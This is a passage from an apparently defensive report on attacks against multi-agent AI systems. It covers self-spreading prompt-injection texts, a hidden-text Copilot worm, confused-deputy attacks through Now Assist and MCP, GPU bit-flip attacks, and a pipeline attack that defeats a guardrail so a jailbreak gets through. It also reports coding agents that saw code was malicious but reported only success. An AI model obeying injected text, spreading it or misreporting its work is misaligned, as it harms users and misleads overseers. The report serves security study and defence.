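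The researchers evolved texts for four actions: leaving an advertisement in a file, secretly altering a programming tool, deleting a user's files, and running an installation script from an unknown source. The texts for all four spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and among agents running Gemini 3 Flash. An attempt to evolve a text that stole secrets failed on Haiku 4.5 but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

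Sonnet 4.6 refused and warned the other agent, even when the researchers put the text in Sonnet's own identity file. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5, although both had rejected the idea of AI dominance in the coding test. A model's resistance to one text is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another.

### Identity files and ordinary files

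Whether a carrier infected the next agent depended heavily on where it had saved the text. The table shows how the action texts spread. The first row is the agent that the researchers infected by hand, and the other rows are agents infected by another agent.

| Where the carrier held the text | Share of later carriers | Infected the next agent | Failed because of the carrier | Failed because of the next agent |
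|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file, planted by hand | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Identity file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files only | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the gap between 55% and 17% comes from carriers that never tried to persuade anyone. After a restart, an agent with a clean identity file often overlooked or dismissed the instructions in its other files. Excluding failures due to the carrier, the success rates are much closer, at about 71% for identity files and 55% for other files.

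Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that agents are much more susceptible when an editable file feeds into their system prompt. This is plausible, and a good reason to make such files read-only. Doing so might not bring the rate down to 17%, however, because the agents themselves chose where to save the text, and those that kept it out of their identity files may also have saved weaker versions of it.

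### How many contacts keep an attack going?

If each carrier meets k clean agents and infects each with probability p, it causes R = k × p new infections on average. With three contacts per carrier:

```
identity file:  3 × 0.55 = 1.65
other files:    3 × 0.17 = 0.51
```

At 1.65 new infections per carrier, 100 carriers would lead to about 1,200 new infections in the fifth generation, compared with three or four at 0.51. The attack grows when k is greater than 1/p, so it needs two contacts per carrier at a 55% success rate and six at 17%. If the later carriers were always split 88 to 12, as in the table, the average rate would be about 50%, and three contacts would lead to about 1.5 new infections per carrier.

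These sums treat p as constant, but it varies. The 55% is the chance of infection when the software has connected a clean agent to a carrier that already holds the text in its identity file, and the text is one the researchers had selected for spreading. The 17% applies when the carrier holds the text only in other files. Neither figure is the chance that a random agent becomes infected, and neither applies to a model such as Sonnet 4.6. An infected agent also doesn't necessarily carry out the harmful action. For example, some agents inspected the installation script before running it.

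The rate also changes with the agents' circumstances. It fell when agents had coding tasks, mostly because carriers worked on leftover project files and didn't pass the text on. It also fell when the prompt presented the exchange as social media, which made agents more suspicious, and rose when the target's identity file was blank. As an outbreak grows, more of a carrier's contacts already carry the text, which the factor (1 − c) in Gu and colleagues' equation accounts for. The number of contacts varies too, so 1.65 illustrates the threshold but doesn't predict a real outbreak.

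### Twenty hops

Papadopoulos and colleagues ran chains of 20 hops to see how the texts changed over time. They staged 20 meetings at each hop, divided among the agents infected at the previous hop. Between hops, they erased everything except the identity file. All four action texts reached the last hop.

This is weaker evidence of growth than it sounds, because each hop had 20 meetings and a chain ended only if all 20 failed. Even at a constant infection rate of 17%, only about 2.4% of hops would end a chain, and about three in five chains would reach hop 20. But at the same rate, an outbreak would die out if each carrier had three contacts. The long chains do show that a text can still be contagious after being copied 20 times.

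When the researchers compared versions from the last hop in new meetings, some mutated versions of the advertisement and the installation script spread better than the others. Successful changes included crediting the text to a named agent and softening its commands. For the other two actions, altered versions appeared but mostly died out.

Texts that carried an ideology were harder to preserve over several hops because agents paraphrased them. One that promoted American dominance turned into a note about depending on the x86 processors and Linux software that the agents ran on, and it kept spreading after its original message was lost. The evolved texts came to include instructions to copy at least some of their wording exactly, so that the content would survive.

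### A one-paragraph warning

The most effective defence in these tests was a paragraph at the end of the agent's identity file. It warned the agent about self-spreading ideas and told it to refuse any request that asked it both to do something and to pass the request on to the next agent. This stopped all four action texts. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded the carrier to remove the text from the carrier's identity file.

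Papadopoulos and colleagues then evolved new texts to get past the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 candidates, none had spread beyond one hop. This is stronger evidence than a test against the original texts alone, but they ran the search only on Haiku 4.5. The search also tended to produce texts that openly asked for copying, which is what the warning describes, so a text that disguised the request might do better. The warning also offers little protection when software does the copying, as in *Agent Smith*, or when an attack needs only one hop.

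A warning could also make models in a pipeline refuse ordinary work, since they are supposed to pass instructions on. Before relying on one, the office should check how often this happens with its planner and action model.

### The Copilot for Word worm

Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, disguised the request to copy by hiding instructions in a Word document as small white text on a white background. A reader can't see them, but the model still receives them. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* explains that the software removes colour and font size before passing the text to the model.

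TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* describes two instructions in the hidden text. The first was to halve every financial figure in the report Copilot was drafting. The second, presented as source tracking and formatting, was to copy the instructions into the new document and conceal them. Copilot followed both without telling the user. The new document could then infect other documents, even after the original was gone.

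Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* stresses that the document has to enter Copilot's prompt, so merely opening the file doesn't infect a computer. The document enters the prompt when a user attaches it as source material, or when Copilot finds it while searching the user's files. In the office, a hostile report saved to a shared folder could therefore affect a document whose author never chose to use that report.

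Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, says Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes Microsoft's two attempts to fix it. In early April, Microsoft released a new version of Copilot's editing feature, which blocked the original wording but not a reworded attack. On 14 July it upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5, and by the next day Måløy had broken that fix too, using GPT-5.6.

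Måløy published his findings on 28 July, 144 days after his report, but withheld the exact wording of the attack, which still worked at that point. A Polish article in Telepolis, *W Microsoft Word można zaszyć robaka. Potrafi zrobić duże spustoszenie*, said a further fix was in preparation, but it is unclear whether Microsoft has released one since.

The demonstration shows that a real product could read hostile text, obey it and copy it into a new document, which the laboratory studies could only suggest. But it doesn't measure the rate of spread, which depends on how likely Copilot is to copy the text each time and how many new documents people draft from each infected one. The number of new documents depends on how the infected one is used, since hostile text in a company template could reach every document made from it but wouldn't spread from a report that nobody reuses.

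### Have such attacks spread in the wild?

An attack should count as spreading in the wild only if its victims keep producing new copies after the attacker has stopped. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for this in a collection of posts up to 18 March 2026 from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They removed a spam campaign for a digital token from the 1.4 million posts, which left about 700,000. They then used keywords and a language model to narrow these to about 2,000 posts, by some 400 authors, that seemed written to spread themselves. Finally, they searched for other posts with the same links or phrases, or with similar content.

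In several apparent outbreaks, one or a few accounts had written most of the posts. In the clearest example, seven automated accounts repeatedly asked agents to post in a particular forum and to copy the request into their future posts. A few other agents did so, but they stopped soon after the seven accounts did, which suggests that the request spread at most one step beyond those accounts.

The closest to an exception was a mock religion called Crustafarianism, whose other followers kept posting briefly after its main promoter slowed down. It was also popular with people, so human owners may have spread some of it. The search could have missed subtle attacks because it started from explicit phrases about reposting or changing instructions.

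An experiment on a local imitation of Moltbook supports the negative result. Some evolved posts infected an agent that read them, but that agent's own posts were too diluted to infect other agents. The researchers had moderate success only after they added an ordinary malicious script that overwrote the agent's identity file. Agents running Gemini 3 Flash then passed on the infection about 60% of the time, but the researchers tested only one hop.

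Attackers already use a related technique on real assistants. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports many attempts to plant lasting instructions in assistants' memories, such as an instruction to recommend a particular company. The attack uses a link that fills in a prompt when the user clicks it. The instruction can outlast the session, but it doesn't copy itself, so the attacker has to get each new victim to click a link.

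## How does an attacker gain the permissions of a model they cannot reach?

An attacker gains the permissions of a model they can't reach by getting that model to use them on the attacker's behalf. The attacker only needs to get a request to the model through a source it already accepts requests from, and doesn't need the model's password. Security engineers call a program misused this way a confused deputy. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Hardy and suggest that the designers of multi-agent systems either don't know of it or ignore it.

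### The records model as a deputy

In the payroll theft traced earlier, the mail reader can't open payroll records, but its summary leads the planner to query the records model, which can open them. The payroll database checks whether the account making the query may read payroll, and releases the data because the records model's account has that permission.

Taking more permissions away from the mail reader wouldn't help, because it used only permissions it should have had. The database lacks any information about the person the records model is acting for.

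### ServiceNow's Now Assist

Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the security firm AppOmni, found a confused deputy in Now Assist, the AI product of the business software company ServiceNow. The Hacker News (2025) reported his findings that November.

Now Assist agents can enlist one another even if nobody has put them in the same workflow. A component called the AiA ReAct Engine manages the work, and when it needs an agent, another component, the Orchestrator, searches for the most suitable one. The search covers only agents that are on the same team and marked as discoverable. By default, agents deployed to the same chat assistant joined the same team, and each agent became discoverable when published. Both language models available to customers supported discovery. AppOmni warns that customers often didn't realise their agents were on one team.

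Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. He then created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read other people's. This user filed a ticket whose description told any agent reading it to copy text from a confidential ticket into this one, using other agents if necessary. When the administrator set the first agent to work on the ticket, it used the second to copy the confidential text into the user's ticket, where the user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outsider.

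By default, Now Assist agents run with the permissions of the user who started the interaction. This is usually sensible because it stops ordinary employees from using an agent to read data they couldn't read themselves. In Costello's test, it helped the attacker because an administrator had started the interaction but the attacker had written the instruction.

According to AppOmni, ServiceNow confirmed that it intended this behaviour and updated its documentation to explain it. Costello told The Hacker News that "it's expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". Customers can change those options, but the defaults left them exposed until they learned that they needed to. In the same month, AppOmni (2025) announced a product to stop such attacks, so it had a commercial interest in the finding, but that doesn't cast much doubt on behaviour that ServiceNow acknowledged.

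### Does a request work better when another agent relays it?

In Now Assist, the relay gave the attacker access to an agent with more useful tools. A relay might also make a model more likely to comply. Two experiments compare direct and relayed attacks, but in both, the attacks also differ in other ways.

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to make agents install malware on a test computer. They built the agents with the LangChain and LangGraph frameworks and tested 18 models. Seventeen ran the malicious command when it was in the user's prompt, and 15 ran it when it was in hidden text in a document the agent retrieved. In a third test, the agent that read the document could not use a terminal, but it passed the command to a second agent that had terminal access. All 18 models ran the command in this test, and the user still received a correct answer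 to the original question.

Lupinacci and colleagues tried six prompts on each model, up to three times each, and these figures are the shares of models that failed at least once. By this measure, relaying made a difference for three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 had resisted only the poisoned document, while Llama 4 had resisted both the document and the direct prompt. The gap looks similar for the most effective prompt in each setting, which worked on 78% of models when placed in a document and on all of them when relayed.

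The experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues shows that passing a command through another agent can overcome a model's caution, but not that models trust other agents more than they trust people. The researchers say their design isolates trust between agents as the only relevant factor, but the second agent's only job was to execute the first agent's instructions, which gave it an extra reason to comply. It also received the bare command, without the surrounding text used to pressure the first agent to act at once or ignore what it knew. Such pressure may itself make a model suspicious.

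A further test suggests that the deputy's tools matter more than its trust. Lupinacci and colleagues gave agents running on GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash a tool that could only check whether a network address responds. The direct and document attacks still worked, because the models passed the tool an address with a malicious command attached. The relayed attack failed on all three, because the second agent extracted the address and dropped the rest. The relayed attack worked on all three again when the researchers replaced the tool with a file-search program that can also run other programs.

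Triedman and colleagues used a different kind of deception, in which the attacker puts a false error message in a webpage or file. The message says that the system must run a program to see the contents. When a user asks the system to open the page or file, the agent that opens it reports the error to the orchestrator, which tells a code-running agent to run the attacker's program. Orchestrators need such reports to recover from real errors, but an agent that honestly reports this message makes the attacker's request look like its own.

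They tested the frameworks AutoGen (with three types of orchestrator), Crew AI and MetaGPT, and compared the attack with a user's direct request to run malicious code. The relayed rates below are for an attack delivered through a webpage.

| Model | Refused the direct request | Carried out the direct request | Carried out the relayed attack, by setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 0% | 58–90% |
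| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 6% | 43–100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 37% | 14–88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 41% | 2–60% |

The results of the relayed attack and the direct request differed sharply for the two OpenAI models, which usually refused the direct request, but much less clearly for the Gemini models, which never refused. In MetaGPT, the relayed attack did slightly worse overall than the direct request, succeeding 45% of the time against 50%. Triedman and colleagues report average success rates of 45% to 64% for the five setups, but averaging their figures for individual models gives roughly 49% to 77%.

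Ordinary prompt injections from earlier research succeeded at most 1% of the time in these systems, so the relay alone can't explain the high rates. The false error message, which the direct request lacked, must have contributed. Refusals by individual agents also gave limited protection. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but told the orchestrator only that it had succeeded. The orchestrator then ordered it to run the code.

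The models in both experiments date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer models may well behave differently. But the problem in Now Assist doesn't depend on a model trusting other agents too readily, because an agent that can change records will sometimes receive a harmful request that looks like ordinary work.

### Agents connected through the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang et al., 2026) describes it as having rapidly become a universal standard. For example, a company might put an MCP server in front of a database. An agent sends the server a request in a standard form, and the server queries the database and returns the result.

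An MCP server can easily become a confused deputy, because it often holds credentials that the agent's user doesn't have. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* explains that the protocol leaves developers to decide how a server identifies its callers, how it stores credentials and what it may do in the database. Akamai's researchers used an automated tool to examine about 300 official servers and found vulnerabilities in three widely used projects, one of which received the maximum severity score of 10.

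Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* describes an early demonstration involving Atlassian, which makes support-desk software. In June 2025, the security firm Cato Networks showed that an outsider could file a support ticket with hidden instructions and wait for an engineer to process it with an AI tool. The tool followed the instructions with the engineer's permissions and wrote internal data into the ticket, where the outsider could read it without ever having access to the MCP server.

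In October 2026, independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin published similar findings on chains of agents. According to the French article *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, six organisations had acknowledged MCP-related vulnerabilities over the previous five months: Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government. In his demonstrations, a malicious instruction entered through a minor agent, such as one for translation, which often had weak or no filters. That agent passed the instruction to the next, which followed it because it trusted internal senders by default. Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) adds that such attacks are hard to detect because each agent may be doing the job its developers gave it.

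Two of the vulnerabilities have published scores on CVSS, a standard severity scale that runs to 10. The more serious, at 8, was in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases. The toolbox didn't check where redirects led, so an attacker could use a specially written request to make it follow a redirect and send requests to an internal address. Google's fix restricts the addresses the toolbox may contact and rejects an unsafe base address at startup. *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fixed version as 1.5.0. The other bug, at 2.7, let an attacker insert text into a database query in Rapid7's Bulk Export server. Rapid7 fixed it in September.

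The scores rate the bugs in these two servers, not how often one agent will pass a malicious instruction to another. The fixes are also narrow. Google's toolbox now refuses a forbidden address no matter who requests it, but an agent that trusts every internal sender can still misuse the addresses and data that remain open to it.

A major revision of MCP in July 2026 dealt with some other weaknesses. Before the revision was released, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri wrote in *The New MCP Specification* that it would remove weak authentication methods and stop attackers from taking over sessions at the protocol level. But they warned that developers would become entirely responsible for building the critical security boundaries.

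### Is "protocol pivoting" a new kind of attack?

Mohiuddin calls his technique protocol pivoting. The attacker enters through one protocol and exploits the trust between protocols to reach something available only through another. For example, an agent might receive a task through MCP and pass it on through Agent2Agent, which IBM's *What are AI agent protocols?* describes as an open standard for communication between agents. Each protocol may secure its own entry point, but the record of who authorised the task can get lost when the task passes from one protocol to the other.

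Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec, who has also researched attacks on MCP, disagrees and considers this essentially a form of prompt injection, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*. The attack does begin that way, when an agent reads hostile text and treats it as an instruction. But this doesn't explain how the text comes to control a server that the attacker can't reach.

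Elad Meged of Novee Security makes this distinction in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), where he calls prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism". He extracted secrets from an automated coding system in which one stage approved a command because it looked safe and another published the output by default. Neither decision was wrong on its own.

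"Confused deputy" already describes this sort of failure, including cases with only one protocol, such as Now Assist. The new name draws attention to the point where one protocol hands a task to another, which the team responsible for either protocol might overlook. That is useful to engineers and standards bodies, but it doesn't identify a new weakness in models. The two scored bugs, a failure to check an address and a failure to clean a query, are also of long-familiar kinds, and both can be dangerous within a single protocol.

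### Narrowing permissions along the chain

A basic remedy is to give each agent its own credential. If all four models in the office share an account, the payroll database can't distinguish the records model from the mail reader. With separate credentials, the office can limit each model to the tools its role requires, provided the software checks the credentials at every call (the identity boundary discussed earlier). In the six-agent test in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, restricting tools by role eliminated privilege escalation. Guardrails in the system prompts had left four of the six agents open to at least one action outside their role.

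Separate credentials wouldn't stop the payroll theft, though, because the records model would be using its own credential for its own job. The office also needs to limit the authority each model can pass on. The planner could receive a permit for one task, such as reading last year's pay statement for employee 214, instead of a standing right to request any record. It could pass on only this permit or a narrower one. If hostile text then led the planner to request the whole payroll file, the database would reject the request.

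The permit should start from the permissions of the original requester, or else the planner could simply begin with a broad one. Let P(x) be the set of actions that x may perform or request. If a request passes through agents a₁ to aₙ, its effective permission is the intersection of all the sets along the chain:

```
E = P(requester) ∩ P(a₁) ∩ P(a₂) ∩ … ∩ P(aₙ)
```

An action is in E only if everyone in the chain may perform or request it. Adding an agent can therefore shrink E but never enlarge it, so an attacker gains no permissions by going through a more powerful model.

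Suppose the planner may request any payroll record and the records model may read any, while the mail reader has no payroll permissions at all. A former employee, once the office has verified their identity, may request their own pay statement. The two emails from earlier then give:

```
stranger:         none ∩ none ∩ all ∩ all           = none
former employee:  own statement ∩ none ∩ all ∩ all  = none
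```

The rule stops the theft, but it also blocks the former employee, because the mail reader comes between them and the records model. The office can fix this by letting the mail reader forward requests for individual statements without letting it read the statements. The former employee's effective permission then covers only their own statement, while the stranger's is still empty.

This depends on knowing who sent the request. If the planner relied on the mail reader's summary for that, a hijacked mail reader could attribute the stranger's request to employee 214. Ordinary software therefore has to establish the sender's identity and attach it to the request. Because an attacker can forge a sender's address, the software could, for instance, require former employees to log in to a website. Sending the statement only to the address on file would limit the damage if an attacker got past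 the login.

### What the intersection rule blocks

Starting the chain with the person who made the request wouldn't have stopped the attack on Now Assist. The administrator and the agents acting for the administrator could read both tickets, so the confidential ticket was in the intersection, E. The rule works only if the chain also includes the author of any text that might direct the agents. Adding the low-privileged user, who couldn't read the confidential ticket, removes that ticket from E.

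But including authors blocks a lot of useful work. The administrator could no longer ask an agent to compare a new ticket with older ones that the new ticket's author can't read. In the office, a payroll clerk might ask the planner to enter the bank details from a new employee's email. The rule would forbid this because the new employee isn't allowed to change payroll records, even though the clerk is.

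One defense is for software to show the clerk the exact change and ask for approval. If the clerk approves, the change becomes the clerk's own request, and the new employee's permissions no longer matter. AppOmni recommends that users review each action by a tool that can change records or send email, and reports that the attacks on Now Assist worked only when tools ran without such supervision. But the review has to show what the action will do. In the Atlassian demonstration, the support engineer set off the attack without knowing that the ticket contained instructions. AppOmni also recommends dividing agents into teams that each handle one task, which limits which other agents a hijacked agent can use when a review fails.

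The intersection rule also blocks some work that deputies exist to do. Suppose a manager may know a department's total wage bill but not anyone's salary. The records model has to read the salaries to add them up, but they fall outside the intersection because the manager may not read them. The office can solve this by defining the total as a separate operation that the manager may request, and having ordinary code read the salaries and return only the sum. The office would still have to refuse totals for very small departments, since a one-person department's wage bill is that person's salary.

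## Can models that exchange no messages still harm one another?

Models on the same server can harm one another without exchanging messages, because they share memory and software. An attacker may be able to use these to read or change the work of a model that receives none of the attacker's text. Narrowing the permissions that models pass along a chain doesn't help, because no request passes between them. These attacks usually need more access than a hostile email does, since most require the attacker to run a program on the shared machine.

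### What models on one server share

Suppose the office runs its mail reader and its records model on one server with one graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic. Both models' weights are in the GPU's memory. Their programs also use the same operating-system kernel, the core program that controls access to the hardware. This is true even if each runs in its own container, a common type of sandbox that uses the host's kernel.

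A single program may serve both models. To save time, it may cache earlier computations and combine several requests to one model into a batch, which the GPU processes together.

| Shared resource | What can go wrong | Properties at risk |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | A hostile program alters or reads another model's weights, or crashes the GPU | All three |
| Kernel | Code that breaks out of one container takes over the others | All three |
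| Serving software | A bug exposes or stops every model that the program has loaded | All three |
| Prompt cache | Response times reveal what another user sent | Confidentiality |
| Batch | One request changes or delays the answer to another | Mainly integrity and availability |

Operators can also overlook a channel that carries ordinary text. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages through a shared channel.

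### How repeated reading can ruin a model

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Reading one row repeatedly makes charge leak from the rows nearby. The chip regularly refreshes the charge, but enough reads between two refreshes can turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Security engineers call this Rowhammer. The attacker reads only their own data, so the usual access checks don't stop the attack.

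*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to demonstrate Rowhammer on a discrete NVIDIA GPU, an A6000 workstation card with GDDR6 memory. Flipping a bit took at least 12,300 activations of a single row between refreshes. The card has a defence that refreshes the neighbours of heavily used rows early, but it seemed to track only 16 rows in each bank, or section of memory, so cycling through 17 or more rows defeated it. The researchers found eight bit flips in the four banks they tested on the A6000, and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

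The attacker also has to get the victim's weights into vulnerable memory. In the experiment, the attacking program searched its own memory for bits that flipped, then released a block containing one. A widely used memory manager gave that block to the next program that requested memory, which was the victim loading a model. The attacker still held the neighbouring rows and could hammer them.

The damage depends on which bit of a weight flips. The victims stored weights as 16-bit numbers, each with a sign, a five-bit exponent E and a ten-bit fraction m. For ordinary values, the weight is:

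```
w = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + m/1024)
```

The top bit of E adds 16 to the exponent. It is 0 in any weight smaller than 1, and flipping it to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Flipping one of the fraction bits that Lin and colleagues used changes a weight by at most about 6%. The table compares the two flips on five image classifiers.

| Model | Accuracy before | After a flip in the top exponent bit | After a flip in a fraction bit |
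|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

The classifiers choose among 1,000 labels, so random guessing would get 0.1% right. The figures after a flip are the worst of 50 attempts, each on a different weight, but eight attempts were enough to cut accuracy by more than 99% on average. The same attack did little to models with 32-bit weights, because none of the flips the researchers had found fell on the top exponent bit. An operator would also quickly notice a model that had become useless.

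Error-correcting memory stops this attack by storing extra bits that let the hardware repair any single flipped bit. On the A6000, it uses about 6.5% of the memory, and Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3% to 10% in machine-learning applications. Systems with such cards therefore leave it off by default.

### Getting past error correction

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of flip to steal data. They targeted page tables, the records that determine which parts of GPU memory a program can reach. The attacking program corrupted an entry in its own page table, which let it rewrite that table and so read or change anything in the GPU's memory. They extracted a language model's weights and another program's cryptographic keys, then took control of the host computer. They assumed that error correction was off.

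Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *GPUThor*. Earlier attacks spent most of their time reading decoy rows to evade the chip's defence. GPUThor reads the rows next to the target much more often than the decoys, producing about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. The card's error correction can repair one flip in each 16 bytes and detect two, but with so many flips, some 16-byte pieces contain two or three.

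With error correction on, four banks of the A6000 produced 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't repair. Each error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it, and the attack caused about one an hour. The researchers also found one triple flip, which the hardware treated as a single flip and corrected wrongly, without stopping any program.

Both kinds of error let the researchers take over the host. After a detected error, the attacking program could still use the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds, which was long enough for a takeover if the host's IOMMU, the hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach, was off. The triple flip worked even with the IOMMU on. Finding usable flips took about four days on a machine with no other users.

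Lin and colleagues found bit flips on four types of card, but could test error correction only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the others didn't let them turn it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly says that the attack takes over the host on all four with error correction on. The researchers found no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tried, or on cards with HBM, the memory in most data-centre GPUs.

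A notice from OSG (2026), whose members share computers for research, relays NVIDIA's updated advice that operators combine error correction with IOMMU isolation, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each GPU. A driver update alone doesn't fully fix the problem. NVIDIA says IOMMU isolation can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. The triple flip is a rare exception.

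All three attacks require the attacker to run code on the GPU. A hijacked mail reader only produces text, so a hostile email wouldn't be enough by itself. The office would be exposed if its GPU also ran programs written by a coding agent, jobs from another company, or a model file with a program hidden inside it.

### A model file that contained a program

In 2024, researchers at the cloud-security firm Wiz used a malicious model file to get into other customers' resources at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They modified a copy of a legitimate model so that loading it would give them remote control of the program that loaded it. They could do this because the model used pickle, a file format that can contain code as well as weights. They then uploaded it as a private model and asked Hugging Face's service to run it.

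The researchers then obtained credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service, which supplies them to programs on the provider's machines. They used these credentials and common configuration mistakes in the system managing the containers to reach other customers' datasets, applications and models, which had never received a message from the researchers' model.

Hugging Face advises against using pickle files in production and recommends Safetensors, a format that stores weights without code. This removes one route of attack, but a service that runs customers' own programs still has to contain them. Wiz's *SAPwned* argues that AI services are especially prone to this kind of failure because running a customer's model amounts to running arbitrary code. SC Media's *SAP AI Core flaws show risks of training AI in shared environments* describes the SAP flaws as Wiz's third such finding,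 after those at Hugging Face and Replicate. According to SecurityWeek, SAP patched all five flaws on 15 May 2024. Wiz sells cloud security, but its finding rests on access its researchers gained rather than on its opinion of the risk.

The serving program can have flaws even if every model file is safe. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) lists vulnerabilities in Triton Inference Server, NVIDIA's program for running models and answering requests to them. Upgrading to version 26.05 or later fixes them. The advisory doesn't describe what an attacker could do. Until an operator knows, it is safest to assume that a flaw in a serving program affects every model the program has loaded. Running a separate copy for the records model would limit the damage, but it would use some additional memory and require extra maintenance.

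### Timing a shared prompt cache

An attacker may also learn about another user's prompt from a server that has no bugs. Before a language model starts its answer, it computes intermediate results for every token in the prompt. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a developer's standing instructions, so a server can save these results and reuse them to start answering sooner. If the server reuses results across users, an attacker can guess how another user's prompt begins, send the guess and time the response. A fast response suggests that someone recently sent the same text.

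This threatens only confidentiality, because reusing the results doesn't change the answer. It also works only under certain conditions:

- The attacker can send prompts to the same model and control them from the first token, since a difference at the start prevents reuse of everything after it.
- The other user's results are still in the cache.
- Reuse saves enough time to stand out from ordinary delays.
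- The attacker has a fairly short list of plausible guesses.

The method is better suited to checking whether someone has sent a known document than to reading unknown text. Suppose an attacker knows a payroll prompt except for a six-digit code, and each digit is one token. Confirming the digits one at a time would take at most 60 guesses, 10 for each digit. But one more matching token saves very little time, and repeating a guess to get a better measurement doesn't help, because the first try puts the guess itself in the cache. Servers may also reuse results only in blocks of several tokens. If the whole code fell within one block, the attacker would need up to a million guesses.

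A stranger who emails the office couldn't easily exploit a shared cache, because the software puts its own instructions before the email and the stranger can't time the model directly. An employee with access to the same model might be able to. The office can prevent this by giving each user or security level a separate cache and sharing cached results only for text that everyone may see, though the server then repeats some work. ANSSI recommends checking AI systems for leaks through timing or energy use, which might let an attacker reconstruct a model's response.

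### Competition within a batch

Requests in the same batch normally don't affect one another's answers, but they can in some mixture-of-experts models. Such a model contains several smaller networks, or experts, and a router that sends each token to one or a few of them. Some implementations limit how many tokens an expert accepts from a batch, so that no expert delays the rest. With T tokens in the batch, k experts per token, N experts in total and a safety margin f, a typical limit is:

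```
C = f × k × T / N
```

For example, a batch of 800 tokens with eight experts, one expert per token and a margin of 1.25 gives a limit of 125 tokens per expert. If an attacker's request fills an expert with 125 tokens, any of the victim's tokens that would have gone there must skip it or go to another expert. The model may then answer the victim differently, although nobody has changed its weights or the victim's prompt. In principle, the victim's tokens can also change the attacker's answer, which could reveal something about the victim's request.

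The attacker has to share a batch with the victim, predict which expert the router will choose, and have the attacking tokens processed before the victim's. The implementation must also apply the limit across all the requests together. An operator can prevent this by dropping the limit or applying it to each request separately, though the GPU's work is then distributed less evenly. If the operator batches only requests from the same security level, those requests can still interfere with one another, but outsiders can't affect the records model's answers. This also makes batches smaller, which uses the GPU less efficiently.

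### Combining a crash, a bit flip and a jailbreak

*Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) combined software and hardware weaknesses in one attack on a pipeline of models. The first model rewrote users' requests, which tends to make a carefully worded jailbreak fail. The second, the guardrail, checked whether the request was safe, and the third generated the answer. The attacker knew this design and could run a program on the same physical machine as the target models, but had no administrator rights.

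The attacker first crashes the rewriting model through a flaw in its software. Pipelines often treat rewriting as optional, so the request continues without it. The attacker then flips a bit in the guardrail's copy of the request so that it looks safe. The generator has its own copy in separate memory and receives the jailbreak unchanged.

Banerjee and colleagues tried three kinds of flip. Changing a harmful word into another word fooled the guardrail 82% of the time, and making it ignore the harmful word worked 72% of the time. The best method was to make the guardrail pay enormous attention to one random word, which drowned out the rest. It worked 94% of the time, and it also needs the least precision. The jailbreak itself succeeded 82% of the time. For the best method, they calculated the overall success rate as:

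```
0.973 × 0.94 × 0.82 = 0.75
```

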